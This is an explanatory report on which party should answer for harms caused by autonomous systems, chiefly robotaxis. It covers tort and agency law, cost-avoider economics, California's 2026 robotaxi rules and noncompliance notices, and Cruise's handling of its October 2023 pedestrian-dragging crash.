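# Fleet operators as the accountable principal for autonomous systems

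## Who can be made to answer for an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts for long stretches without a person directing each step. The most familiar kind is the robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. AI agents that book travel or write and run code are a newer kind. When such a system hurts someone, damages property or breaks a rule, courts and regulators have to find a person or company to answer for it. They may look to the user, the maker or the fleet operator, which is the company that puts many autonomous systems into service, decides where and when they run, and staffs their support, whether or not it built them. The *accountable principal* is the party that law, regulators and injured people treat as answerable for what the system does. Whether the fleet operator should be that party depends on what it would have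 to answer for and what it can do about it.

One evening in May 2023, a Jaguar run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was pulling over in San Francisco at about 6 miles an hour when it touched the left rear bumper of a parked vehicle. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's filing with the federal road-safety regulator, the car was driving itself, both vehicles were damaged, and nobody reported an injury. To keep the example simple, we can assume that a paying passenger sat in the back and the driver's seat was empty.

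The owner of the parked car can turn to many parties. They include the passenger, who ordered the trip and may have picked the spot; the taxi's owner; the carmaker; the developer of the driving system; the fleet company that sent the car out that evening; a remote worker who may have been advising it; and an insurer covering one or more of them. Waymo fills several of these roles itself. It develops the driving system, runs the service and, as CBS News reported of the vehicles in a later recall, owns the cars. Elsewhere two or three firms divide these jobs, and it then matters a good deal which firm does which.

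### The driving terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all of a vehicle's driving within set conditions.

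The technical name for "all the driving" is the *dynamic driving task*. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' regulations, includes in this task steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and sounding the horn. It excludes scheduling trips and choosing destinations. Decisions such as whether to send a car out on a given night, and into which streets, therefore belong to somebody other than the driving system.

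The *operational design domain* is the set of places, road types, weather and hours in which the system is designed to work. If a driverless car leaves that domain, or something important breaks, the system has to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.

Robotaxis run at Level 4. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, defines a Level 4 system as one that does all the driving in certain circumstances, with no human standing by to take over and the people inside just passengers. At Level 3, a human must take the wheel when the system signals, and at Level 2, the human has to stay engaged the whole time. SAE assigns these roles based on the system's design rather than the person's behaviour, so a driver who stops watching the road under adaptive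 cruise control is still the driver. Similarly, a passenger under California's rules may summon the car and enter a destination, but does not engage the technology, monitor it or drive.

A remote worker who gives the car information or advice is providing *remote assistance*, and the car is still driving itself. If the worker steers or brakes in real time, that is *remote driving*, and the car has a human driver again.

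### Four duties

Holding a company accountable for a scraped bumper can mean that it must pay for the harm, explain what happened, stop the system, or fix it. These duties require different powers, though people tend to conflate them and one company can have all four. The company needs money to pay for the harm, data to explain it, control over the cars to stop them, and access to the code to fix the system.

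The owner of the parked car wants to be paid, and payment can be slow even when the defendant looks obvious. Wilson's *Get Out Of The Car And Leave* reports a complaint from Patrick Harral, an Arizona man who said that a child riding in a Waymo opened a door into his car and that the taxi's onboard system then told the passengers to leave. Harral described ten days of calls, forms and emails before his TikTok videos got the company to call him. This is one man's account, and Waymo had not commented when the article appeared. In this variation on the bumper example, a passenger did the damage, so the child's family might in the end owe the bill, but Harral could find out who they were only through Waymo.

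A federal standing order requires the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has served with it to report a crash if the driving system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the impact. They have five days if, for example, someone died or went to hospital. If the only result is property damage likely to exceed $1,000, they have until the fifteenth of the following month. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Each company is independently responsible for reporting, but one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. The order defines the operator as the entity operating the vehicle, which does little to identify the operator when two companies each do part of the operating.

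Stopping can apply to one car or a whole fleet. A remote assistant can alert a single car that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. The operator can keep all its cars in the depot. The state can also withdraw permission to run them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, has discretion to revoke permits, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

Fixing an autonomous system usually means updating its software. NHTSA's *Investigation PE24016*, which began in 2024, examined reports of Waymo cars hitting gates, chains and parked vehicles, or apparently disobeying traffic controls. Waymo changed the software to deal with the chains and gates, and had updated the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, according to its own filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a formal recall four months later, on 1 May 2025,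 to meet reporting obligations, although the company had been discussing the collisions with NHTSA in the meantime. In its recall notice, NHTSA (2025) listed the product as the driving system, with 1,212 units, under Waymo's name. The agency closed its investigation that July after examining 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions, and finding no systemic safety violations, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025).

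All four duties fell to Waymo because it both develops the driving system and runs the cars. If one firm wrote the driving system and a ride-hailing company ran the cars, the ride-hailing company's insurer would pay for the bumper. The ride-hailing company would know which car it was and why it was on that street, while the developer would have the logs that show how the system misjudged the gap, so each could give about half of an explanation. Either might be able to halt the cars, the ride-hailing company by calling them in and the developer by disabling the software, but only the developer could repair the fault.

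### The legal routes

Congress has passed no liability statute for self-driving cars. Claims therefore rely on state law and ordinary tort theories, as described in *Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026), an overview by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) explain that a claimant usually has to show a harm, a duty of care towards the victim, a breach of that duty, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. They also point out that carelessness is a state of mind, which lawyers can ascribe only to humans. A claimant relying on negligence in its ordinary sense therefore has to find careless people behind the machine. At a fleet operator, these might be staff who skipped a sensor cleaning or managers who sent cars out in fog that the system could not handle.

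Under *product liability*, the claimant must show that a defect in the product caused harm. The defect may be in the design, the manufacture or the warnings, and Sartor and colleagues consider design the most relevant. Courts compare a design with the state of the art, a feasible alternative, or what users could reasonably expect. Greenberg Traurig finds that courts are increasingly willing to treat the driving system as the product, as they would brakes or an airbag.

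This approach mostly holds makers responsible. At Levels 4 and 5, Sartor and colleagues assign responsibility mainly to manufacturers and programmers. They hold the user responsible only when the car goes beyond its operational design domain or the user asks the system to disengage. They frame the problem as a choice among driver, manufacturer and algorithm developer, which leaves no obvious place for a fleet operator that neither built its cars nor drives them. Greenberg Traurig, however, includes fleet operators among the parties to whom liability may shift.

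An *employer's liability* for its employees requires no fault by the employer. Under the rule in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, employers are liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Los Angeles had pulled over by itself when its test driver took control by pressing the accelerator. The driver hit a parked car and kept accelerating down a hill into three more parked vehicles, according to Waymo's account in California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). If that driver was Waymo's employee, the vehicles' owners need only show that the driver was careless to hold the company liable. If the software had been driving, the rule would not cover its mistakes, because software is not an employee. The rule would apply again if a remote worker made a mistake, but so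 would the risk that the most junior person involved will be blamed.

*Strict liability* makes a party pay without proof of carelessness. American courts already apply a version of it to some defective products, but the claimant still has to prove the defect. A broader version would make the operator pay for any harm its cars cause, even without a defect. Greenberg Traurig describes an ongoing debate over strict liability and a "reasonable computer driver" standard. Some courts have imposed strict liability, but legislatures have so far adopted neither approach.

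If a self-driving taxi damages a car's bumper, the choice of legal route may decide whether a claim is worth bringing. An expert who could say whether the software that judges gaps was defective would probably charge more than the repair costs. Under broad strict liability, the car's owner would only have to show that the taxi hit the car.

*Licensing* applies before anyone gets hurt, and it compensates nobody by itself. California's regulator grants a deployment permit only if the manufacturer's testing satisfies it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". Inside Global Tech notes that the regulations don't define this phrase. But a licence can carry conditions that serve the other duties, such as insurance. Greenberg Traurig puts the cover that California, Nevada and Arizona require for driverless testing at over $5 million.

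### Principals, agents and software

The word "principal" comes from agency law, the body of rules for people who act through other people. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that the principal is the party who controls the agent and for whom it acts, and that the relationship begins when both agree to it. The law then treats what the agent does within its authority as the principal's own act. For example, if a shop manager orders stock, the shop's owner owes the supplier.

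A computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, according to the official comment to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, as quoted in Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. The Restatement, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law, is not a statute, but courts rely on such summaries. Principal and agent must both be persons, meaning that they can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. A program, like an animal or an inanimate object, is an instrumentality of whoever uses it.

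Powell wants to change this. On Powell's reading, the Restatement's drafters had simple automated programs in mind, not systems that can cope with unanticipated events, and they hedged their classification with the words "at present". Powell would have the law recognise autonomous systems as persons, either directly or through a limited liability company that has no members and that the software controls. Desai and Riedl disagree. Agency law disciplines human agents partly through the prospect of losing their position, and they see little sense in aiming incentives and penalties at what is still software. They would instead use agency law to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for engineering that meets that specification. Personhood would in any case do little for the owner of the parked car. A robotaxi with legal rights but no money cannot pay for a bumper, so someone would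 have to fund or insure it, which leaves open who that should be.

A fleet operator is therefore a principal only by analogy, because a driving system cannot consent to act as an agent. The analogy still has some substance, since the operator has chosen to do business through these cars, controls where they go and keeps the fares, and human principals answer for their agents largely for reasons like these. The rule about instrumentalities doesn't settle the matter either. It treats a program as an instrumentality of the persons who use it, and a robotaxi has at least two kinds of user: the passenger, who uses the car to get home, and the operator, who uses the driving system to earn money.

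### The economic case for the operator

Doctrine determines whom a claimant can sue. The best-known argument about whom the law ought to make liable comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Calabresi proposed that accident law should minimise the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. Liability should then fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm for the least money.

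Some invented numbers help. Say a fleet scrapes 100 parked cars a year at $3,000 each, for a total of $300,000. The operator can prevent 80 of those scrapes by moving its pick-up points off narrow streets, which costs it $60,000 a year. The developer can prevent the same 80 by retraining the software to judge gaps better, which costs $200,000 a year. Either measure avoids $240,000 of damage, so either is worth taking. But the total bill, counting the 20 scrapes that still happen, is:

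- $60,000 + $60,000 = $120,000 if the operator acts
- $200,000 + $60,000 = $260,000 if the developer acts

If the operator is liable, it will move its pick-up points out of self-interest. If the developer is liable instead and the two do not bargain, the developer will retrain the software, which saves the same number of bumpers but costs $140,000 more.

If ten such fleets run the software instead of one, moving the pick-up points costs each fleet $60,000, or $600,000 altogether. The software fix still costs $200,000, because the developer does the work once and copies it. The developer is now the cheapest avoider and should bear the loss. On these figures, that is true once four fleets run the software. The argument therefore favours operator liability for local hazards, like an awkward street or a parade, and developer liability for a fault that turns up in every city where the software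 runs.

In "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980), the economist Steven Shavell observed that the amount of harm depends on how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when it decides how many cars to run. If an extra hour of empty cruising between fares earns the operator $2 and causes $3 of damage on average even with faultless care, the operator will run the hour under negligence because other people bear the $3. It would park the car under strict liability, because it would have to pay for the damage and would lose $1.

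The operator decides fleet size, service hours and empty miles, so this is a strong argument for making the operator strictly liable. It isn't conclusive, because a developer that charges by the mile could, if it were liable instead, include the expected damage in its fee, and the operator would still bear the cost. Shavell also recognised that strict liability gives potential victims less reason to moderate their own activity, though this seems a small worry with parked cars.

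### Software the operator did not write

Operators can fairly object that they cannot inspect or repair software that another company wrote. Waymo responded to the collisions with chains and gates by releasing new software, which it could do because it had built the system. An operator using another company's system could have kept its cars away from gates, or off the road, while it waited for the developer to fix the software.

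The usual answer is that the operator can pay first and then recover the money from the maker, through an indemnity clause in their contract or a lawsuit over the defective system. The operator is better placed to do this than the person harmed. The owner of the parked car has a $3,000 loss, no contract with the developer and no access to the logs, while the operator has a hundred such losses a year, trip data for each, and a supplier that wants to keep its business. Calabresi made the related argument that when nobody can tell who the cheapest avoider is, the loss should fall on the party that can most cheaply strike a deal with whoever it turns out to be. In the ten-fleet example, each operator would pay the developer up to $60,000 for the software fix, and $20,000 from each would cover it. Operator liability can therefore still get the code repaired if the companies can agree on a deal.

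Fleet operators may not be able to recover their losses from the developer. A large developer can cap its liability or refuse to indemnify a small operator, and a small developer can go bankrupt. Even a generous indemnity provides only money. An operator that has one can pay for damage and stop its cars, but it can only partly explain a failure and must wait for the developer to fix it. To do better, it would have to negotiate for access to logs, notice of software changes and deadlines for fixes. Otherwise, a legislature would have to impose those duties on the developer directly, which is roughly what Britain and Germany attempt by giving developers and operators separate legal roles.

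## California's robotaxi permits and tickets without a driver

A paid driverless service in California needs permission from two regulators. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allows the vehicles onto public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousine companies, allows the company to carry paying passengers.

Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a DMV permit does not replace any other licence a company needs. A company with only a testing permit may give rides to the public but may not charge for them. To collect fares, it needs a DMV deployment permit and must also meet the CPUC's requirements. The DMV issues its permits to a "manufacturer", while the CPUC's requirements apply to companies that operate robotaxis. The law firm Covington notes that the DMV's new rules of April 2026 left those CPUC requirements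 unchanged.

The CPUC and the DMV have not always acted together. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the CPUC to refuse Waymo a citywide commercial service, citing emergency calls about cars that had stopped in traffic for minutes to hours. That August, the CPUC let Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, run its paid service around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV then got Cruise to halve its fleet. This account comes from the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing.

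Few companies with DMV permits get beyond testing with a driver. By the Assembly's count, 36 companies hold permits to test with a driver, six have received permits to test without one, and three have received permits to deploy without one. Cruise was one of the three but lost its permit.

### Why Waymo counts as a manufacturer

Waymo fits its driving system to cars that other companies build, such as the Jaguar in the bumper example. Under section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, as reproduced in LegalFina's *Section § 38750*, a carmaker that builds a car with autonomous technology already in it is the manufacturer. If the technology is added later, the manufacturer is "the person that modifies the vehicle by installing autonomous technology". Waymo is therefore the manufacturer of the converted Jaguar. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires Waymo to give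 its manufacturer's licence number when it applies to deploy its cars.

The same section defines an "operator" as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". When the seat is empty, the operator is the company, or perhaps an employee who dispatches the car, because a passenger by definition doesn't engage the technology. A glossary from the California DMV misstates the definition, so that the empty seat itself seems to engage the technology. The error probably does little harm, because the important duties fall on the manufacturer, which has to carry the insurance, file the reports, keep the software up to date and answer the tickets.

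The distinction makes no practical difference to Waymo, which is both manufacturer and fleet operator. It would matter to a ride-hailing company that bought converted cars and ran them on another firm's driving system. The DMV's rules call a registered owner or lessee that is not the manufacturer an "end user", so they would class the ride-hailing company with private owners of self-driving cars. The manufacturer must not let the system drive an end user's car until the car has the latest validated updates. California therefore gives the manufacturer the duty to fix the system, and some of the power to stop it, even when another firm runs the fleet. The ride-hailing company would answer mainly to the CPUC.

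The manufacturer also has a duty to pay, but it only has to show that it can meet court judgments of $5 million, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. The amount is the same for any fleet size, so it comes to $500,000 a car for a fleet of ten and $5,000 a car for a fleet of a thousand. A company backed by Alphabet can pay far more if a court orders it to, but one bad crash could exhaust a small firm's cover. The vehicle's owner must also carry the ordinary insurance that California requires for every car.

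### From a test driver to an empty seat

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted the rules that now govern all this, announcing them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now proceed in order, first testing with a driver in the seat, then testing without one, and only then deploying. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the same mileage as the DMV for each stage. For a service that will run without a driver, the minimums are:

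| Vehicle | Miles with a test driver | Driverless test miles | Total before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicle (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Ordinary car | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

The Assembly's paper leaves out the second 50,000 miles for ordinary cars, but the regulation requires both sets for a driverless service. Trucks, which California barred until April, may do most of their required miles in other states.

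Driving 100,000 miles without a serious crash is, by itself, weak evidence of safety. If serious crashes happen at a steady rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A company with no serious crashes in 100,000 miles can therefore be 95% confident only that its cars have fewer than three per 100,000 miles, or about one every 33,000 miles. The US has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven. According to the Assembly, permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, so the 100,000-mile threshold is about 1% of a year's testing by the industry.

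The mileage requirement can keep unprepared newcomers off the road, but it gives the DMV little information about competent ones. The DMV relies on the *safety case* to assess them. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Covington counts 14 areas that it must address. The federal regulator has for years invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, but companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products. California's safety case is compulsory, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to review it.

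Much of the safety case is about running a fleet. The company has to describe how it inspects and repairs its cars, how remote staff assist the cars and how it investigates incidents. It may also have to state its expected fleet size. So the DMV addresses the company as a manufacturer but also examines it as an operator.

The company also needs a modified permit before making any of seven changes, which include adding new areas, new types of road such as freeways, and new hours such as nights. A modification requires further testing, usually 25,000 miles for an ordinary car.

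Some of these rules may not last. Covington reports that the California Teamsters have vowed to challenge them in court, and that state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them. Certain design requirements, such as the voice link for emergency crews, may also cover matters that federal law reserves for the national regulator.

### Stalled cars in place of disengagements

For years the best-known statistic about self-driving cars in California was the number of *disengagements*. A company testing its cars had to report each year how often the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. The count reflected the caution of test drivers as well as the quality of the software, since a driver who took over at every doubtful moment made the company look worse than one who waited. It was also a poor measure of a commercial service, which has no test driver. Companies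 with deployment permits did not have to file disengagement reports. The state did not require them to file crash reports either, although the DMV received those anyway.

The new rules drop disengagement reports. Every permit holder must now send the DMV the full text of the crash reports it files under the federal standing order, and must keep reporting to California in the same format if the federal government rescinds that order. The DMV can also ask for sensor data and camera footage from the 30 seconds before a collision, which the car must record and the company must keep for three years. The rules don't give the owner of a damaged car the right to request this data. Companies may mark material as confidential, and the public can expect at most a redacted version.

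Other reports became due in late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. Companies must report their mileage every month, as well as any malfunction that made a test driver take over, even if a simulation suggests that it would have ended harmlessly. During testing they must also report hard braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. Braking counts as hard if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. A robotaxi that brakes unnecessarily risks being hit from behind, and the Assembly cites research in which 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

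The report that matters most to other road users covers *immobilizations*, in which a driverless car stops in a travel lane and can't go on until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. The Assembly notes that, until now, the DMV learned of these events from social media and the news. Companies must now report the location, how many minutes the car stood there, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. They must also report whether several of their cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other.

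The definition doesn't seem to cover a stop in which a car blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives off by itself after advice from a remote assistant, because nobody has retrieved or driven the car. Yet the reporting form has an entry for cars that moved on a remote assistant's command. A company that reads the definition narrowly could leave many of the stops that annoy a city most out of its reports.

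### Restrictions short of suspension

Before April 2026 the DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but had no milder sanction, and it acted against only two companies. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV pulled the company's permit. Federal investigators found that a tiny rounding discrepancy could register as an error in the car's location and shut down the driving system. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately and recalled three vehicles. It got its permit back in late 2022 on condition that a safety driver rode in the car. The other company, Cruise, lost its permits after a crash in October 2023. Cruise had halved its fleet two months earlier, but the DMV had no power to order this, so the cut was voluntary.

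The DMV can now order that kind of cut. Article 3.7 lets it reduce the number of cars in an area, limit the territory or types of road, shorten the hours, or require a test driver or support worker on board. The DMV ordinarily gives 15 days' notice before it suspends or revokes a testing permit, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury if it waits for an investigation to finish. The company can demand a hearing. It can also send data showing that it has dealt with the problem, and the restriction ends if the data satisfy the DMV.

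On 17 November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an imminent hazard (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Robotaxis had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo referred to construction zone "encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). In one incident, a driverless Waymo tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026).

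Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to suspend Waymo's permit, persuade the company to accept a voluntary limit, or leave the freeways open. The ban kept Waymo off freeways but let its service on city streets continue. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the country, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. A state can stop cars only within its borders, but California's order was enough to make Waymo use its control over the whole fleet.

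### One notice, from the street to the DMV

Sanctions like these are for serious trouble, and police had no good tool for everyday offences such as an illegal turn, because a ticket for a moving violation goes to a driver. Parking fines were easier because they attach to the vehicle. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, created a substitute for the moving-violation ticket called the *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*. It also introduced duties towards emergency crews, including a dedicated telephone line and a way to order cars out of an area.

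The Assembly's paper says that officers could issue notices from 1 January 2026, but this must be a mistake. The regulation gives 1 July 2026, and so do Sidley and Covington. January would also have been too early under the statute, because Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752* allows notices only after the DMV has issued regulations for them, which it did in April.

Suppose an officer sees an empty robotaxi run a red light at 9 p.m. on a Monday and pulls it over. A light in the cabin shows that the driving system is engaged. The officer records this on a notice, along with the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the number plate. The officer then leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company worker at the scene.

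The company now has 72 hours from receipt to pass the notice to the DMV. If its staff find the notice at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the deadline is 7 a.m. on Friday. If the officer marked it for priority review because the car's driving seemed to put people at risk, the company has 24 hours, so the deadline is 7 a.m. on Wednesday. The regulation doesn't define "receipt", so a company might argue that it hasn't yet received a notice left in an empty car.

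After a traffic stop, the officer has no duty to send the DMV a copy of the notice. The DMV relies on the company to submit it, and the Assembly complains that the police have no clear way to check that the company did. The complaint is slightly overstated, because an officer who issues a notice without stopping the car must send copies to both the DMV and the company within 72 hours of the incident. But in the red-light example, a company that lost the notice would be breaking the rules, and the DMV might never find out.

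Once the DMV has the notice, it can ask for sensor data, audio and video of the stop. It can also send a *preliminary information notice*, a formal request that may cover every incident of the same type, the causes, the software version and what the company has done to prevent a repeat. One robotaxi's ticket for running a red light can therefore lead the DMV to ask how often the same software has done so across the fleet, whereas a human driver's ticket concerns one act by one person. A company that ignores the request risks its permit. The company may dispute the violation, and under section 38752 a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe.

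The notice always goes to the manufacturer, which makes sense for a driving error such as running a red light. It makes less sense for an illegal stop if a separate ride-hailing company chose the pick-up point, because that fleet operator made the decision and could most easily change it.

### Whether the permit is the penalty

The DMV announced that police could now "cite" companies for moving violations. But the Assembly found that a notice carries no specified penalty, and that it is unclear what the DMV will do when it receives one. A human driver who runs a red light pays a fine and gets a point on their record. In California, a driver who gets four points in a year can lose their licence.

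The argument for the new system is that regulators can penalise a company through its permit. A company that keeps breaking traffic law can lose operating hours, streets, cars or the whole business, and any of these would hurt more than a fine. Penalties designed for human drivers also suit fleets badly. Suppose a careful person drives 12,000 miles a year and gets one ticket every five years, or one per 60,000 miles. A fleet that drives just as carefully for 30 million miles a year would get 500 tickets a year. (Waymo averaged about 22 million miles a year between 2023 and September 2025, according to the Assembly's figures.) Under the four-point rule, the fleet would be off the road in three days, despite driving as well as the careful person. Fines, by contrast, would be too light. At $500 a notice, the fleet would pay $250,000 a year, less than one cent a mile.

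This is a good argument against copying the human system, and the freeway ban suggests that the DMV will use the permit when it sees a danger to life. The argument is less convincing for minor offences, because the DMV is unlikely to shrink a fleet over illegal U-turns and no number of notices obliges it to act. Even a cent a mile would give the company some reason to fix a small fault it could otherwise tolerate.

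The number of notices per million miles would be more useful than a count. The DMV receives the notices and, since late August, each company's monthly mileage, so it could calculate this rate and compare companies, or compare one company's rate before and after a software update. It could then announce in advance the rate at which it would start to cut a fleet's hours or territory. The testing rules do not require it to do this, or require anyone to publish how many notices officers have issued since July or how the DMV responded to them.

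## The Cruise crash of October 2023 and the duty to disclose

The DMV relies on robotaxi companies to forward their own tickets. In October 2023 it also relied on Cruise to explain how one of the company's driverless cars had dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise had developed the driving system and ran the fleet, so it held almost all the evidence. Some officials learned the whole story within a day, but the DMV did not, and it suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash.

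### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a person driving a Nissan hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk at 5th and Market Streets and fled. She had crossed against a red light. The police cited both her and the driver but considered the driver most at fault. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Most of the detailed record comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired to examine Cruise's dealings with officials. Cruise filed the report with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024).

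According to Cruise's summary of an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, the car tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly before the collision. It then misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California adds in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the detection system did not register a person underneath the car.

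Pulling over is one way to reach a minimal risk condition. After a light scrape it is often better than stopping in a traffic lane, where the car may get hit from behind or block an ambulance, but it is a terrible choice when a person is under the car. Dan Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on Quinn Emanuel's report, records that the car reached 7.7 miles an hour and could have gone on for up to 100 feet. It stopped after 20 feet only because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg and the system misread the mismatch in wheel speeds as a broken sensor. No remote worker had chosen the manoeuvre. Cruise's chief operating officer told colleagues that the car moved before remote assistance connected.

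### What Cruise told each audience

The first news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives worked to correct this, and the company issued a press release at 12:53 a.m. describing the hit-and-run. Staff showed reporters a 21-second video that ended at the point of impact and told them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that Cruise's managers knew at this stage that the statement was false.

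Cruise employees knew within hours of the crash that the car had dragged the pedestrian. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told an internal channel with 77 members that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, Wood said he believed so. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting that discussed the dragging. At 6:28 a.m. staff received a link to the full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras. The video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system had not alerted anyone.

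Senior leaders met at 6:45 a.m., considered amending the press statement and decided against it. The communications team kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon, and several outlets published it.

The officials whom Cruise briefed that day learned very different amounts:

| Audience | What Cruise provided on 3 October | When Cruise provided the full video |
|---|---|---|
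| Press | Statement about the Nissan; video ending at impact | Never |
| NHTSA | Briefing at 10:30 a.m.; the video failed before the car moved again | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV | Briefing at 11:30 a.m.; both sides dispute what the video showed | 13 October |
| CPUC | Phone call at about 12:30 p.m. | 19 October |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | The whole video at 3:30 p.m.; officials asked about the dragging | Shown on 3 October |

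Notes from Cruise's meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing record a company lawyer's view that the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case the regulators asked about it. At the briefing, Wood played the video from a home computer with a poor internet connection, and it kept freezing or going blank. Wood paused it after the impact to take questions and never resumed it. The regulators had little basis to ask about the second movement because they hadn't seen it, and nobody from Cruise brought it up.

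Accounts of the DMV briefing differ. The DMV maintains that the video ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended recall seeing the full video, with glitches, but one remembers it as the DMV does. Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer and could not determine which account was right. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that the full video was shown, but considered the dispute irrelevant because Cruise never told the DMV in words that its car had dragged someone.

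The public learned about the dragging on 6 October from *Forbes*, after Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, told one of the magazine's reporters. Cruise had declined to comment. When the DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, the company posted a statement that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video, shortly after the crash. The CPUC had received the video only five days before that post. Cruise employees say the commission had turned down an earlier offer to see it.

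### The written reports

Because Cruise held a deployment permit, it did not have to file a crash report with the DMV, but it did have to file one with NHTSA under the Standing General Order. NHTSA created the order in 2021 because it had been learning of such crashes haphazardly, from the media, local police or companies that chose to call. In 2023 a company had one day to report a crash that injured a pedestrian and, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, had to file an update on the tenth day. Cruise filed another update after about a month.

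Cruise left these reports largely to a paralegal. The first draft went for approval to two lawyers who had attended or prepared for the NHTSA briefing and knew that the car had moved again. One edit changed "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting". Nobody discussed adding that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The paralegal, who later said he had not known about the dragging, filed the report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October.

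For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any updates, "in particular, any status on the ped?" One of them answered "Unfortunately no", meaning that the police had sent no news of the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean that there were no updates at all, and reported that. Only the report of 3 November, which Cruise revised at GM's urging, stated that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward".

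The form's instructions call for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so it is hard to accept the argument some Cruise employees made that the form asked only about the collision itself.

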